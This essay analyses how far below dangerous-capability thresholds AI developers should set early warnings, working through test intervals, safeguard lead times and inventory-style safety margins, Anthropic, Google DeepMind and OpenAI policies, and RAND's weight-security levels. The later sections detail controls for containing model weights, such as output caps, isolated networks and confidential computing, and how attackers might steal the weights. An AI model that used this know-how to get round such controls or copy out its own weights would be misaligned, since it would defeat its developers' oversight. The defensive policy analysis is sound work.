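# Sizing AI early-warning margins by the time needed to build safeguards

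## What a warning margin has to cover

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Once a model has such an ability, the company needs safeguards against theft and misuse of the model, which can take months or years to build. Some developers therefore set an early warning at a test score below the dangerous level and begin to prepare when a model reaches it. The right margin between the two levels depends on how fast models improve and how long it takes to do everything that has to happen after the warning.

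METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers write such arrangements down in advance. By March 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous abilities, eleven covered protecting the model from theft, and eight named conditions for stopping a release.

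### The basic terms

A dangerous-capability test measures how well a model does at a task that stands in for a harmful one. In a common design, the novice uplift trial, people without specialist training attempt safe tasks that use the same skills as weapons work. Some have the model's help and some don't, and the testers compare the results. Anthropic ran uplift trials on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model.

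A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger protections should already be working. One example is Anthropic's CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon, compared with what they could do with 2023's online resources, funding and up to a year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls such thresholds "decision relevant" because they mark the point where a developer needs extra protections to hold or release the model safely.

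A warning level is a test result below the capability threshold, chosen in advance, at which developers should start preparing safeguards. Google calls its warning levels "alert thresholds". Its model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack skill but not the critical level above it, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's disclosure. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses yellow lines for early indicators and red lines for intolerable thresholds. The warning margin is the distance from the warning level to the capability threshold. Developers can express it in ability, computing power or expected months, and they need a growth rate to convert between these measures.

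The test interval is the gap between rounds of tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for smaller developers, requires a new round when a model has four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute is a rough measure of progress that adjusts training compute for better algorithms.

The safeguards come in two kinds. Weight security stops outsiders and insiders from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. For a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons, METR's template requires security that would defeat most cybercrime organisations and insiders. Deployment protections stop people from misusing a model they can reach, for instance by filtering requests and answers, monitoring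 use, or restricting access. The template's example is refusals and filters robust enough that a malicious user gets no meaningful help towards a chemical or biological weapon.

The last term is lead time, which runs from the decision to build a safeguard until the safeguard works and someone has checked it.

### On time as a measurement, late for action

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for alert thresholds that flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Such a warning succeeds if no model passes the critical level between two tests, even if it leaves too little time to put protections in place.

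Even the measuring half is harder than it looks. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how late tests are likely to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. They place danger on a single scale and give a set of tests a sensitivity r, the rate at which the tests detect an ability at each point on that scale. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. If the model's true level is Y, the probability that the tests have found nothing above some level x is

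exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to Y.

When r is a constant k, the chance of having missed a crossing shrinks exponentially as the model moves further past the threshold, and the estimate lags the true value by about 1/k on average.

In Bova and colleagues' example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models gain one unit per time step. The more sensitive set of tests detects the crossing half a step late on average. A set with a quarter of that sensitivity is 1.5 steps late and has just under a 10% chance of never detecting it. If the tests become sparser above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to write harder ones, the less sensitive set misses the crossing 40% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and they explain why sensitivities are hard to infer from real evaluations. The model also leaves out false alarms. Bova and colleagues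 note that research and policy responses take time to set up, but the lag they calculate ends at detection.

Maintenance engineers call the time from the first detectable sign of a failure to the failure itself the P-F interval. Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination* lists the usual conditions for relying on inspections, and two of them apply here. The inspections must come closer together than the P-F interval, and the net interval, meaning the time left after detection, must be long enough to be of some use. The article gives the example of a structure with twelve hidden bolts and two years between the first loosening and a possible collapse. An inspector who spots the problem nine times out of ten needs five inspections to reduce the chance of missing it to one in 100,000, so the inspections come every 0.4 years. Five inspections at that spacing take up the whole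 two years, so if only the fifth finds the problem, no time remains to tighten a bolt.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development for a model at Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before, from tests run over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in an unfinished model called Astra. Although the testing was fast, OpenAI was still putting in the stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Earlier models had already reached High, which provided a warning, but the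 controls for Critical were still unfinished when a model may have reached that level.

### The rule, one term at a time

A developer that could test continuously and without error, and switch on its safeguards instantly, would need no warning margin. Each way a real developer falls short of this adds a term to the margin.

Developers test models at intervals, so a model can pass the warning level without anyone knowing until the next test. In the worst case, it passes the level just after a test, and the ability grows for the whole interval before anyone finds out. The developer cannot choose when the model passes the level. If every moment is equally likely, the average wait is half an interval, and a margin sized to that wait is too small half the time.

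Then people have to analyse the results and decide what to do, and after the decision comes the lead time. Growth continues through both. Finally, the tests may read low, because the testers did not draw out everything the model can do or because the harder tests do not exist. This last term is an amount of ability, so time does not multiply it. Put together:

margin ≥ growth per month × (test interval + time to analyse and decide + lead time) + measurement error

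Suppose an AI's ability, measured in abstract units, grows by 1 unit a month. The developer tests it every 3 months, takes 1 month to decide and 12 months to build safeguards, and its tests may underestimate the ability by 2 units. The margin has to be at least 1 × (3 + 1 + 12) + 2 = 18 units. If the developer counts only the time between tests and the test error, it gets 1 × 3 + 2 = 5 units.

With the smaller margin, the warning level is 0 and the capability threshold is 5. In the worst case, the model's true level is already 2 when its score would first show 0, and this happens the day after a test. The next test, three months later, raises the alarm just as the true level reaches the threshold. The company decides in month 4, and the safeguards work in month 16, thirteen months after the model reached the threshold.

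The lead time makes up most of this sum. It is the time taken by the longest chain of tasks that depend on each other, which can be much shorter than the time for all the tasks added up. Suppose a company must fit out a secure server room (8 months), then move the weights and the staff's tools into it (2 months), then have outside experts try to break in (2 months). Meanwhile, another team trains filters against misuse, which takes 6 months. The tasks add up to 18 months, but the lead time is 12, and hiring more people for the filters would not shorten it.

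Work already under way shortens the lead time only if it is on the longest chain. If the server room is half finished when the warning comes, the lead time falls from 12 months to 8. If the room is complete, only 4 months of that chain remain, and the filters, which take 6 months, become the bottleneck. The server room is a long-lead item, a part that someone must order or start long before use. Once all such items exist, the remaining lead time is the activation time, which is how long it takes to switch the safeguard on.

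Google applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level, but it reserves the option of choosing specific measures only when the model reaches that level. This is reasonable, since Google cannot always foresee which measures will be appropriate. But if it waits, some of the work of building safeguards may begin only at the threshold, when the rule requires that work to be finished.

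### Allowing for uncertainty

Each of these quantities has a range of possible values. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend margins of safety that allow for uncertainty in mitigation as well as in the estimate of risk. Their advice is about thresholds in general, but it also applies to warning margins, and inventory theory has a standard method for calculating how much to add for uncertainty.

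A shop that sells at an uneven rate and waits an uneven time for deliveries must decide how low its stock can fall before it reorders. Bricker, in *Reorder Point*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Iowa, puts that level at the expected demand during the wait plus a safety stock against bad luck. For a warning margin, the stock is the distance left to the capability threshold, demand is the growth of the ability, and the delivery is a working safeguard. Running out means having a dangerous model without protection. The formula is

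reorder point = μ × T + z × √(T × σ² + μ² × s²)

where μ is average growth per month and σ its standard deviation, T is the average wait in months and s its standard deviation, and z sets how much bad luck to cover. A z of 1.65 covers 95% of cases.

A warning margin has to cover the interval between tests as well as the time needed to build safeguards. *Inventory Basics* (Willems, 2001) applies the same reasoning to stock that a firm checks only at intervals, where the firm must hold enough to cover the interval plus the delivery time. In one example, a bottle factory counts its plastic pellets every ten working days and waits five days for a delivery, so it has to plan for fifteen days of use.

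In the worked example, the average wait is 3 + 1 + 12 = 16 months. If the lead time has a standard deviation of 4 months and monthly growth has one of 0.5 units, the square root is √(16 × 0.25 + 1 × 16) = √20, or about 4.5, and 1.65 times that is about 7.4. So 95% cover raises the 16 units to about 23.4, and adding the measurement error of 2 brings the margin to 25.4. Most of the extra 7.4 units comes from uncertainty in the building schedule, which contributes 16 of the 20 under the square root.

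These figures rest on assumptions that fit inventory management better than AI development. The formula assumes that average growth is steady and that each month varies independently, so fast and slow months partly cancel out. But a new training method might speed up growth in every month of the wait. If the 0.5 described uncertainty about the pace of growth over the whole period, the standard deviation would be about 9.2 and the 16 units would become about 31. The formula also assumes that growth and lead time vary independently, which is false if a company rushing to finish a model takes staff away from its safeguards.

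The formula also assumes a roughly bell-shaped spread. *Determining Safety Stock in the Presence of Stochastic Lead Time and Demand* (Eppen and Martin, 1988) uses examples to show that the standard procedure can give results far from the desired ones. *The Effect of Lead Time Uncertainty On Safety Stocks* (Chopra, Reinhardt and Dada, 2003) works through a case where deliveries take 10 periods on average, with a standard deviation of 5 and a long tail of late arrivals. For 95% cover, the formula gives a safety stock of 182 units, but the exact answer is 218. Building projects plausibly have the same kind of tail, since they can take twice as long as planned but almost never finish immediately. If so, 23.4 is somewhat low.

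The same calculations bear on where effort should go, because in this example making delivery times more predictable lowers the reorder point about as much as shortening them. When Chopra and colleagues cut the spread of delivery times by a fifth, the exact safety stock fell from 218 to 181. Cutting the average delivery time by a fifth left it at 218. But a shorter wait also leaves less ordinary demand to cover, so at 20 units a period the full reorder points are almost equal, at 378 for the shorter wait and 381 for the more predictable one.

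Cover of 95% may also not be enough. A shop that runs out in one cycle out of twenty loses some sales and carries on, but a developer may face a given threshold only once, with far more at stake. Raising z to 3, which Willems lists as 99.9% cover, increases the 16 units to 29.4.

### Four ways to close a shortfall

Suppose the developer in the worked example has a margin of 10 units but needs 18, leaving aside the safety stock. In the worst case, the model reaches the threshold in month 8 and the safeguards start working in month 16. The developer can set an earlier warning, start building safeguards before the warning, slow the model's capability growth or restrict its use.

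To warn earlier, the company would lower the warning level by 8 units. This would cause more false alarms, because a weaker result is weaker evidence that the danger is close, and the company may pay for safeguards long before it needs them. The tests also have to work at the lower level. When Bova and colleagues concentrated testing above the threshold, their simulated evaluators lost track of models that were still approaching it. In April 2026 Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" below its critical ones, though it defines them by the significant risks that may appear at that lower level rather than by the time it needs to prepare. Testing monthly instead of quarterly would reduce the 8 units to 6.

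To build ahead, the company would finish 8 of the 12 months of work before any warning arrives. METR's template includes a planning tool for this, a published "security roadmap" that sets out when the developer expects to reach each level of security, in line with expected capability growth. The company has to spend money based on a forecast, but it need not delay model development. Even with every safeguard finished, the margin must still cover the test interval, the decision and the error, which total 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 units, plus any activation time.

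Slowing growth works only from the moment the company decides to do it. By month 4 in the example, the true level is 6 units above the warning level. That leaves 4 units for 12 months of building, so growth would have to stay at a third of its former pace for the whole year. METR's template has the developer halt frontier development, rather than slow it, if it cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting an evaluation. OpenAI took a similar step in August 2026, when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

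Restricting use limits who can reach the model until the safeguards work, without changing the growth or the margin. In the example, the company would withhold the model, or offer it only to vetted users, for the eight months between the threshold and the working safeguards. This can substitute for missing filters, but it does much less for weight security, because a thief who takes the weights does not need an account. OpenAI's pause on internal work with Astra therefore mattered even though the model was not yet on sale, because the weights already existed and people and programs had access to them.

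## Margins sized by the gap between tests: Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were early to put a number on the warning margin. Both chose about 6x effective compute to cover the gap between tests. At the growth rates of the time, a 6x increase took six to nine months, and a badly timed test could leave little or none of that margin.

### The two rules and the reasons for them

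In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to strengthen weight security before training such a model and to strengthen deployment protections before releasing it.

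To avoid reaching ASL-3 abilities by accident, Anthropic would test for them after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It aimed to set the tests to trigger about 6x below the level that worried it.

The stated reason was the risk of overshooting. Developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and a serious test can take a long time because the testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first. Anthropic made the margin larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue while the testers worked. It did not factor in the time needed to build safeguards, although it knew this would be considerable. It called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints"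 that might apply within a year or two and would take substantial effort, investment and planning. It had already started on some of the security work, and it promised to pause if the rest was late.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. The company aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design warning tests that a model should pass before coming within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold. The margin was meant "to account for the gap between rounds of evaluation". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, gives the same explanation for the margin.

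Google would draw up its response plan after a model had passed the warning tests. Some of the protections on its list could not have been ready soon after that. Its strictest level of weight security required chips with confidential computing, which shields data from the people running the machine, and dedicated groups of machines to train and serve the most valuable models. Google considered the technical options for the strictest level of deployment protection an open research problem, so nobody could have said how long that protection would take to build. The company listed forecasting when models would reach critical levels as future work. It also believed it had time. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of then-current models and planned to have the framework fully in place by early 2025.

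Effective compute grows by multiplication, so the margin left after a test interval is the original margin divided by the interval. Suppose a model passes the warning level just after a test. Under Anthropic's 4x rule, the next test comes with 6/4 = 1.5x left before the capability threshold. Under Google's 6x rule, 6/6 = 1x is left, so the test gives its warning only as the model reaches the critical level. Google wanted to be confident that models would pass the warning tests in time, so it may have set the actual warning level somewhat lower, but it gave no figure for the extra distance.

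### What 6x was worth in months

If effective compute grows g-fold in a year, an m-fold margin lasts 12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months. Estimating g requires estimating how fast companies add computing power and how fast better methods let them do more with the same amount.

According to a footnote in the next major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the compute used to train leading models grew about 4.2x a year from roughly 2018 to May 2024, and better algorithms were worth a further 2.8x a year. Both figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It studied the algorithmic part with academic partners in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Multiplied together, the figures give about 12x a year. Anthropic added an informal estimate of 3x a year for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and software that lets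 a model use tools, which brings the total to about 35x a year.

| Growth in effective compute | 4x interval | 6x margin | 1.5x left after a late test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 12x a year | 6.7 months | 8.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 35x a year | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |

The 12x row better fits how Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute. The company proposed using cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and this mostly captures the main training run. However, Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute also counted improvements in fine-tuning, which supports using the 35x row.

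The quarterly tests would have helped if they had been as thorough as the 4x ones. At a growth rate of 12x a year, a model gains only 1.9x in three months, so a late alarm would still leave 5.7 months to build safeguards.

These are averages over several years, and effective compute can grow much faster within a single training run. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, refers to outside estimates that the largest runs usually last three to four months. In a four-month run at a constant pace, a model that passes the warning level one-sixth of the way through would reach the capability threshold 3.3 months later, at the end of the run. If the 4x test comes when the run is two-thirds complete, about 40 days of training remain. This calculation assumes that the model's ability keeps pace with the compute spent so far, which Anthropic warned may not be true in the middle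 of a run.

Recent estimates of the long-run average are close to the old ones. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, puts the growth of effective compute at about 10x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of roughly 3x to 4x a year for algorithmic progress alone. With compute still growing at 4.2x a year, effective compute would grow 13x to 17x a year, and a 6x margin would last about eight months.

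Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower figure by experiment. They trained small models with combinations of the published training recipe and public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data made training 12.0x more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7x more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44x in six years, or a little under 2x a year, and a 6x margin would last about ten months. But they used small models, easy benchmarks and only public methods, so the leading companies may well have improved faster.

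At the other extreme, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's benchmark score is falling. That rate matters for how soon other developers catch up, and much less for how fast the leading model approaches a threshold. An objection in the comments under the post is that 60x is too high even for catching up.

The growth rate of training compute may also change. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that it was constant from 2019 to 2025, but they doubt that this rate will necessarily hold until 2030. A slowdown would make every margin last longer.

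OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing at 12x a year before the change, and a given drop in loss still corresponds to the same multiple of effective compute, a 6x margin would shrink from 8.7 months to about 1.2.

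That figure is rough. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training runs for two years and then got the gains from two years of delayed research at once. In that case, the earlier growth was probably slower than 12x, 6x would last longer than 1.2 months, and the new pace may not continue. The average would still be a poor planning figure, because a developer whose gains arrive in bursts has to size its margin for the bursts.

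Effective compute can also miss progress altogether. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after their main training, yet o3 scored 149 for capability against GPT-4o's 127. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, accounts for much of that difference. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A 4x trigger measured by loss would therefore not have required a new test between those two models. A trigger based on raw compute would also have missed GPT-5, which took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains. In such cases, only the tests scheduled by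 calendar would have caught the progress.

### A margin for two years of building

Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and the company keeps training throughout. If effective compute grows 12x a year, it grows 12 × 12 = 144x in that time. Anthropic's 4x test interval raises the margin to 576x, and Google's 6x interval raises it to 864x. At 35x a year, the two years alone require a margin of 1,225x. None of these figures includes an allowance for test error.

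In its framework, Google roughly estimates that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger, so its warning level sat at a model about half the size of the dangerous one. If the same relation holds over a longer range, a 144x margin puts the warning at a model seven to thirteen times smaller. A test hard enough to show that someone could build a weapon with the dangerous model might well show nothing in the smaller one, so the developer would need different, easier tests.

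In September 2023, Anthropic thought ASL-3 might become relevant within a year or two. If that was right, Anthropic had already passed a warning level set 144x below the threshold by the day it published the policy. A margin sized for two years of building would therefore have required it to start work on all the safeguards immediately.

### OpenAI's lead times without a number

Three months after Anthropic's policy, OpenAI directly addressed the time needed to build safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to forecast how risks were developing "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". OpenAI (2023) explained that many of the protections for its High and Critical levels, such as hardening security, would "require adequate lead time to implement". It planned an internal "preparedness roadmap" to prepare for these needs in advance.

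OpenAI also had to harden its security by the time a model reached High. A forecast that a model would reach High was enough to trigger this requirement, so the work could start before any test showed that a model had reached High. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, which happens about every 3.3 months at a growth rate of 12x a year, and its preparedness team was to report to the leadership every month.

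OpenAI never stated how far ahead it would forecast, how likely reaching High had to be before work began, or how many months hardening would take. A forecast made four weeks before a model reached High would have met OpenAI's wording but left too little time for any work that takes a year.

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, no longer mentions lead times or the roadmap. OpenAI now commits to starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before formally deciding that it has. The older idea remains only in the thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, one sign of which is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI treats High as the point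 by which it must have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that it will need at Critical.

Unlike either 6x margin, this warning level was chosen to leave time for building safeguards. The amount of time is still unspecified, and the ability that the level tracks would shorten it. If research speeds up fivefold on the way from High to Critical, growth that used to take a year would take 2.4 months.

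### Whether a promise to pause can replace a wide margin

The small margins are defensible if a developer stops training when a test triggers the warning. Capabilities then stop growing while the developer builds safeguards, so the margin doesn't need to cover that time. It only needs to cover the interval between tests, the time taken to decide, and test error. A short warning then delays the company without making anyone else less safe.

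By that standard, Anthropic's 6x margin was tight but sensible. The interval between tests accounts for 4x. A month for testing and deciding, the target Anthropic set itself in 2024, accounts for another 1.2x at a growth rate of 12x a year, which leaves about 1.2x for error. Google's 6x margin was the same size as its interval between tests, so it left no room for testing and deciding or for error.

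Anthropic's promise was also fairly specific. If a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If it had already passed ASL-3, the company would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and its partners would keep the models they already had, so some income would continue. Google promised only to put development or deployment on hold, or to use more precise warning tests to continue safely up to the critical level. More precise tests reduce the allowance needed for error, but the safeguards would still have to be built.

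If a safeguard takes two years to build and nobody has started on it, the pause lasts two years, and competitors who continue at 12x a year gain 144x. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model partly because competition left it too little time to do the equivalent work on a larger one. A company under that kind of pressure would find it very hard to keep to a two-year pause.

The policies also let developers relax their commitments. Anthropic could decide that a test had triggered too early and write a new one. That is proper if the test was too cautious, but a company facing a long pause has a strong motive to think it was. Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling recklessly. In 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.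 Version 2 of OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception, provided OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer. In the 2023 version, pausing was a last resort.

Even if the company keeps to its pause, an existing model can become more dangerous because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. Anthropic informally estimates these gains at 3x a year. At that rate, a model that stops exactly 6x below the capability threshold could reach it in about 20 months without further training by its developer, if a thief had the weights and used the newest methods. A model with 1.5x left would take between four and five months. Over a two-year pause, the gains would reach 9x, more than the whole margin. The estimate is rough, and these gains probably don't fully accumulate on an old model. Still, in 2024 Anthropic included headroom for models that someone steals or modifies in the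 months after testing. Keeping the weights secure during the pause would help more than any plausible margin.

One company's pause also doesn't restrain the others. Google makes a similar point in its 2026 framework, noting that some protections do much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them. So a promise to pause can substitute for a wide margin when the safeguards are a few months away. When they are years away, the pause hurts the company more every month while gradually providing less protection.

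### What replaced the numbers

Anthropic dropped the 6x margin in October 2024 after concluding that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. It kept the 4x trigger but lengthened the calendar trigger from three months to six, because the quarterly schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Since the two triggers count separately, a model could gain almost 4x from its main training and, at 3x a year, another 1.7x from six months of later improvements before a new round was due. Multiplied together, these gains come to almost 6.9x, which is more than the old 6x margin. Anthropic replaced that margin with a required argument that each model was far enough below the thresholds, including an informal forecast of how it would score at the next round.

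In its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans by date instead. Google still ties its alert thresholds to the next full assessment, and OpenAI relies on its judgment of when a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

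## RAND's five security levels and the years needed to climb them

To size a warning margin this way, a developer must estimate how long its safeguards will take to build. For weight security, the available estimates use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), a research organisation long involved in US national security. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop, and expected some of the work for SL5 to take years. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reached about SL3.

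### How RAND drew up the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for government national security bodies, and the rest were security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats.

The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, such as exploiting out-of-date software, bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these against real organisations. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. The researchers generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it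 protects against. Eight of the attacks were feasible only for the two strongest classes, which are mostly states, so a company that has prepared for criminals may never have considered them.

These scores summarise the opinions of experts, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence | Security team |
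|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | No set number | Can be one person |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | No set number | Qualified staff on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 2 | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state-level attacks |
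| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | As SL4, plus a dedicated group that hunts for unknown flaws |

A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed. RAND words its definition of SL5 more cautiously than those of SL3 and SL4. An SL3 or SL4 system "can likely" stop its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so.

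RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, and gives a benchmark that lists the minimum measures RAND thought would stop them. The difference matters when rating a company, because a company can take every listed measure and still be breached by attackers who have improved since RAND wrote the list. The security that METR's template requires for a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons corresponds roughly to SL3.

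### What takes so long

RAND's benchmarks list measures without schedules, so readers have to infer which ones are slow from what they involve. Much of SL1 and SL2 consists of products a company can buy and good habits it can enforce. From SL3 upwards, the company has to change how its researchers work, and later it needs hardware that other companies must first design.

At SL3, reducing the number of people with access to the weights probably takes the longest. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection with limited output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Everyone else would use narrow interfaces, such as one that accepts text and returns text. Many research tools need to read the weights freely, and RAND warns that popular software for debugging models and studying their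 internals fits none of the permitted arrangements. The company therefore has to rebuild its tools or move people into isolated rooms while the research continues.

RAND gives the example of a server limited to releasing 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year. Some leading models already took up more than a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) in 2024. A thief might need only a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises companies to treat the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than 28 years to steal through that server.

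RAND also suggests a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take the 100 gigabytes of weights in two months. That rate is far above RAND's own guideline of about 1% of the weights a year, so the allowance protects the weights only if an attacker could take over very few accounts.

At SL4, the limit on output covers every connection out of the protected servers, and hardware enforces it, so an intruder who controls the software cannot lift it. RAND gives the example of limiting total output per year to 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or about 8 billion words of plain text at six bytes a word. A service with a million customers could send each about 8,000 words a year. The company could run several protected sites, each with its own allowance, but it would then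 have more copies of the weights to guard. RAND's experts heatedly debated whether such limits would ruin legitimate use, and RAND says more research is needed to set the right figure.

The connections would run through specialised chips that cannot execute arbitrary programs. RAND suspected standard cloud services could not provide this isolation, so a company that rents its computers might need a special arrangement or a different data centre.

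SL4 also calls for confidential computing, set up so that the chips release only the model's answers. Google's strictest level also called for confidential computing in 2024. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the most promising next step, and RAND thought it feasible in the near term. But in mid-2024 it was not ready for production on the graphics processors that run AI models, and the existing versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. A developer that buys its chips has to wait for the manufacturer to fix this, then install the new hardware.

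Finding qualified staff also takes time. SL4 requires at least ten people with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, in both attack and defence. Few people outside governments have that experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

SL5 adds equipment that nobody had built when RAND wrote its report. The company would train its models on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave in any form. Customers cannot use a model on an isolated network, so for models in service RAND proposed adapting the hardware security module, a tamperproof device that guards encryption keys, to hold a whole model. The device would run the model and allow limited further training but would be physically unable to release the weights.

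RAND knew of no such device and left many design questions open, such as how to keep copies of the weights synchronized across many chips during training. Someone would also have to prove mathematically that the critical hardware works as specified. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

A year later, basic questions about SL5 were still open. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, asked whether a company could keep serving a model at all under SL5. Thiergart also named three obstacles that money alone would not remove quickly: US security clearances take too long for the industry, many key engineers are not US citizens, and there is no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States.

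### How many years

RAND wrote that some of the efforts needed for SL5 "may require years to implement". It generally advised companies to finish one level before investing in the next. But a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years should start on the slow measures from the higher levels in parallel.

SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on a conversation with two of RAND's authors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, gives a more exact figure. It says the necessary measures, such as the secure hardware and the isolated networks, could take up to five years to implement. It attributes this figure to the report and does not quote either author on it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives five years of research and development for SL5. Both use RAND's scale and may have taken the number from the same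 place, so they should probably count as one estimate.

Most of the shorter figures are plans or deadlines. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo proposes a national programme in which the White House would coordinate the work across government for two to three years, but does not forecast that SL5 will exist by the end. The proposal's target for new hardware is at least Technology Readiness Level 5, the middle of a nine-level scale and well short of a finished product.

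Each step in its plan for data centres also depends on the one before. The government would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small prototypes, and only then start full-scale construction, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wrote that if national security depended on protecting AI systems tomorrow, the United States would be "years away" from managing it.

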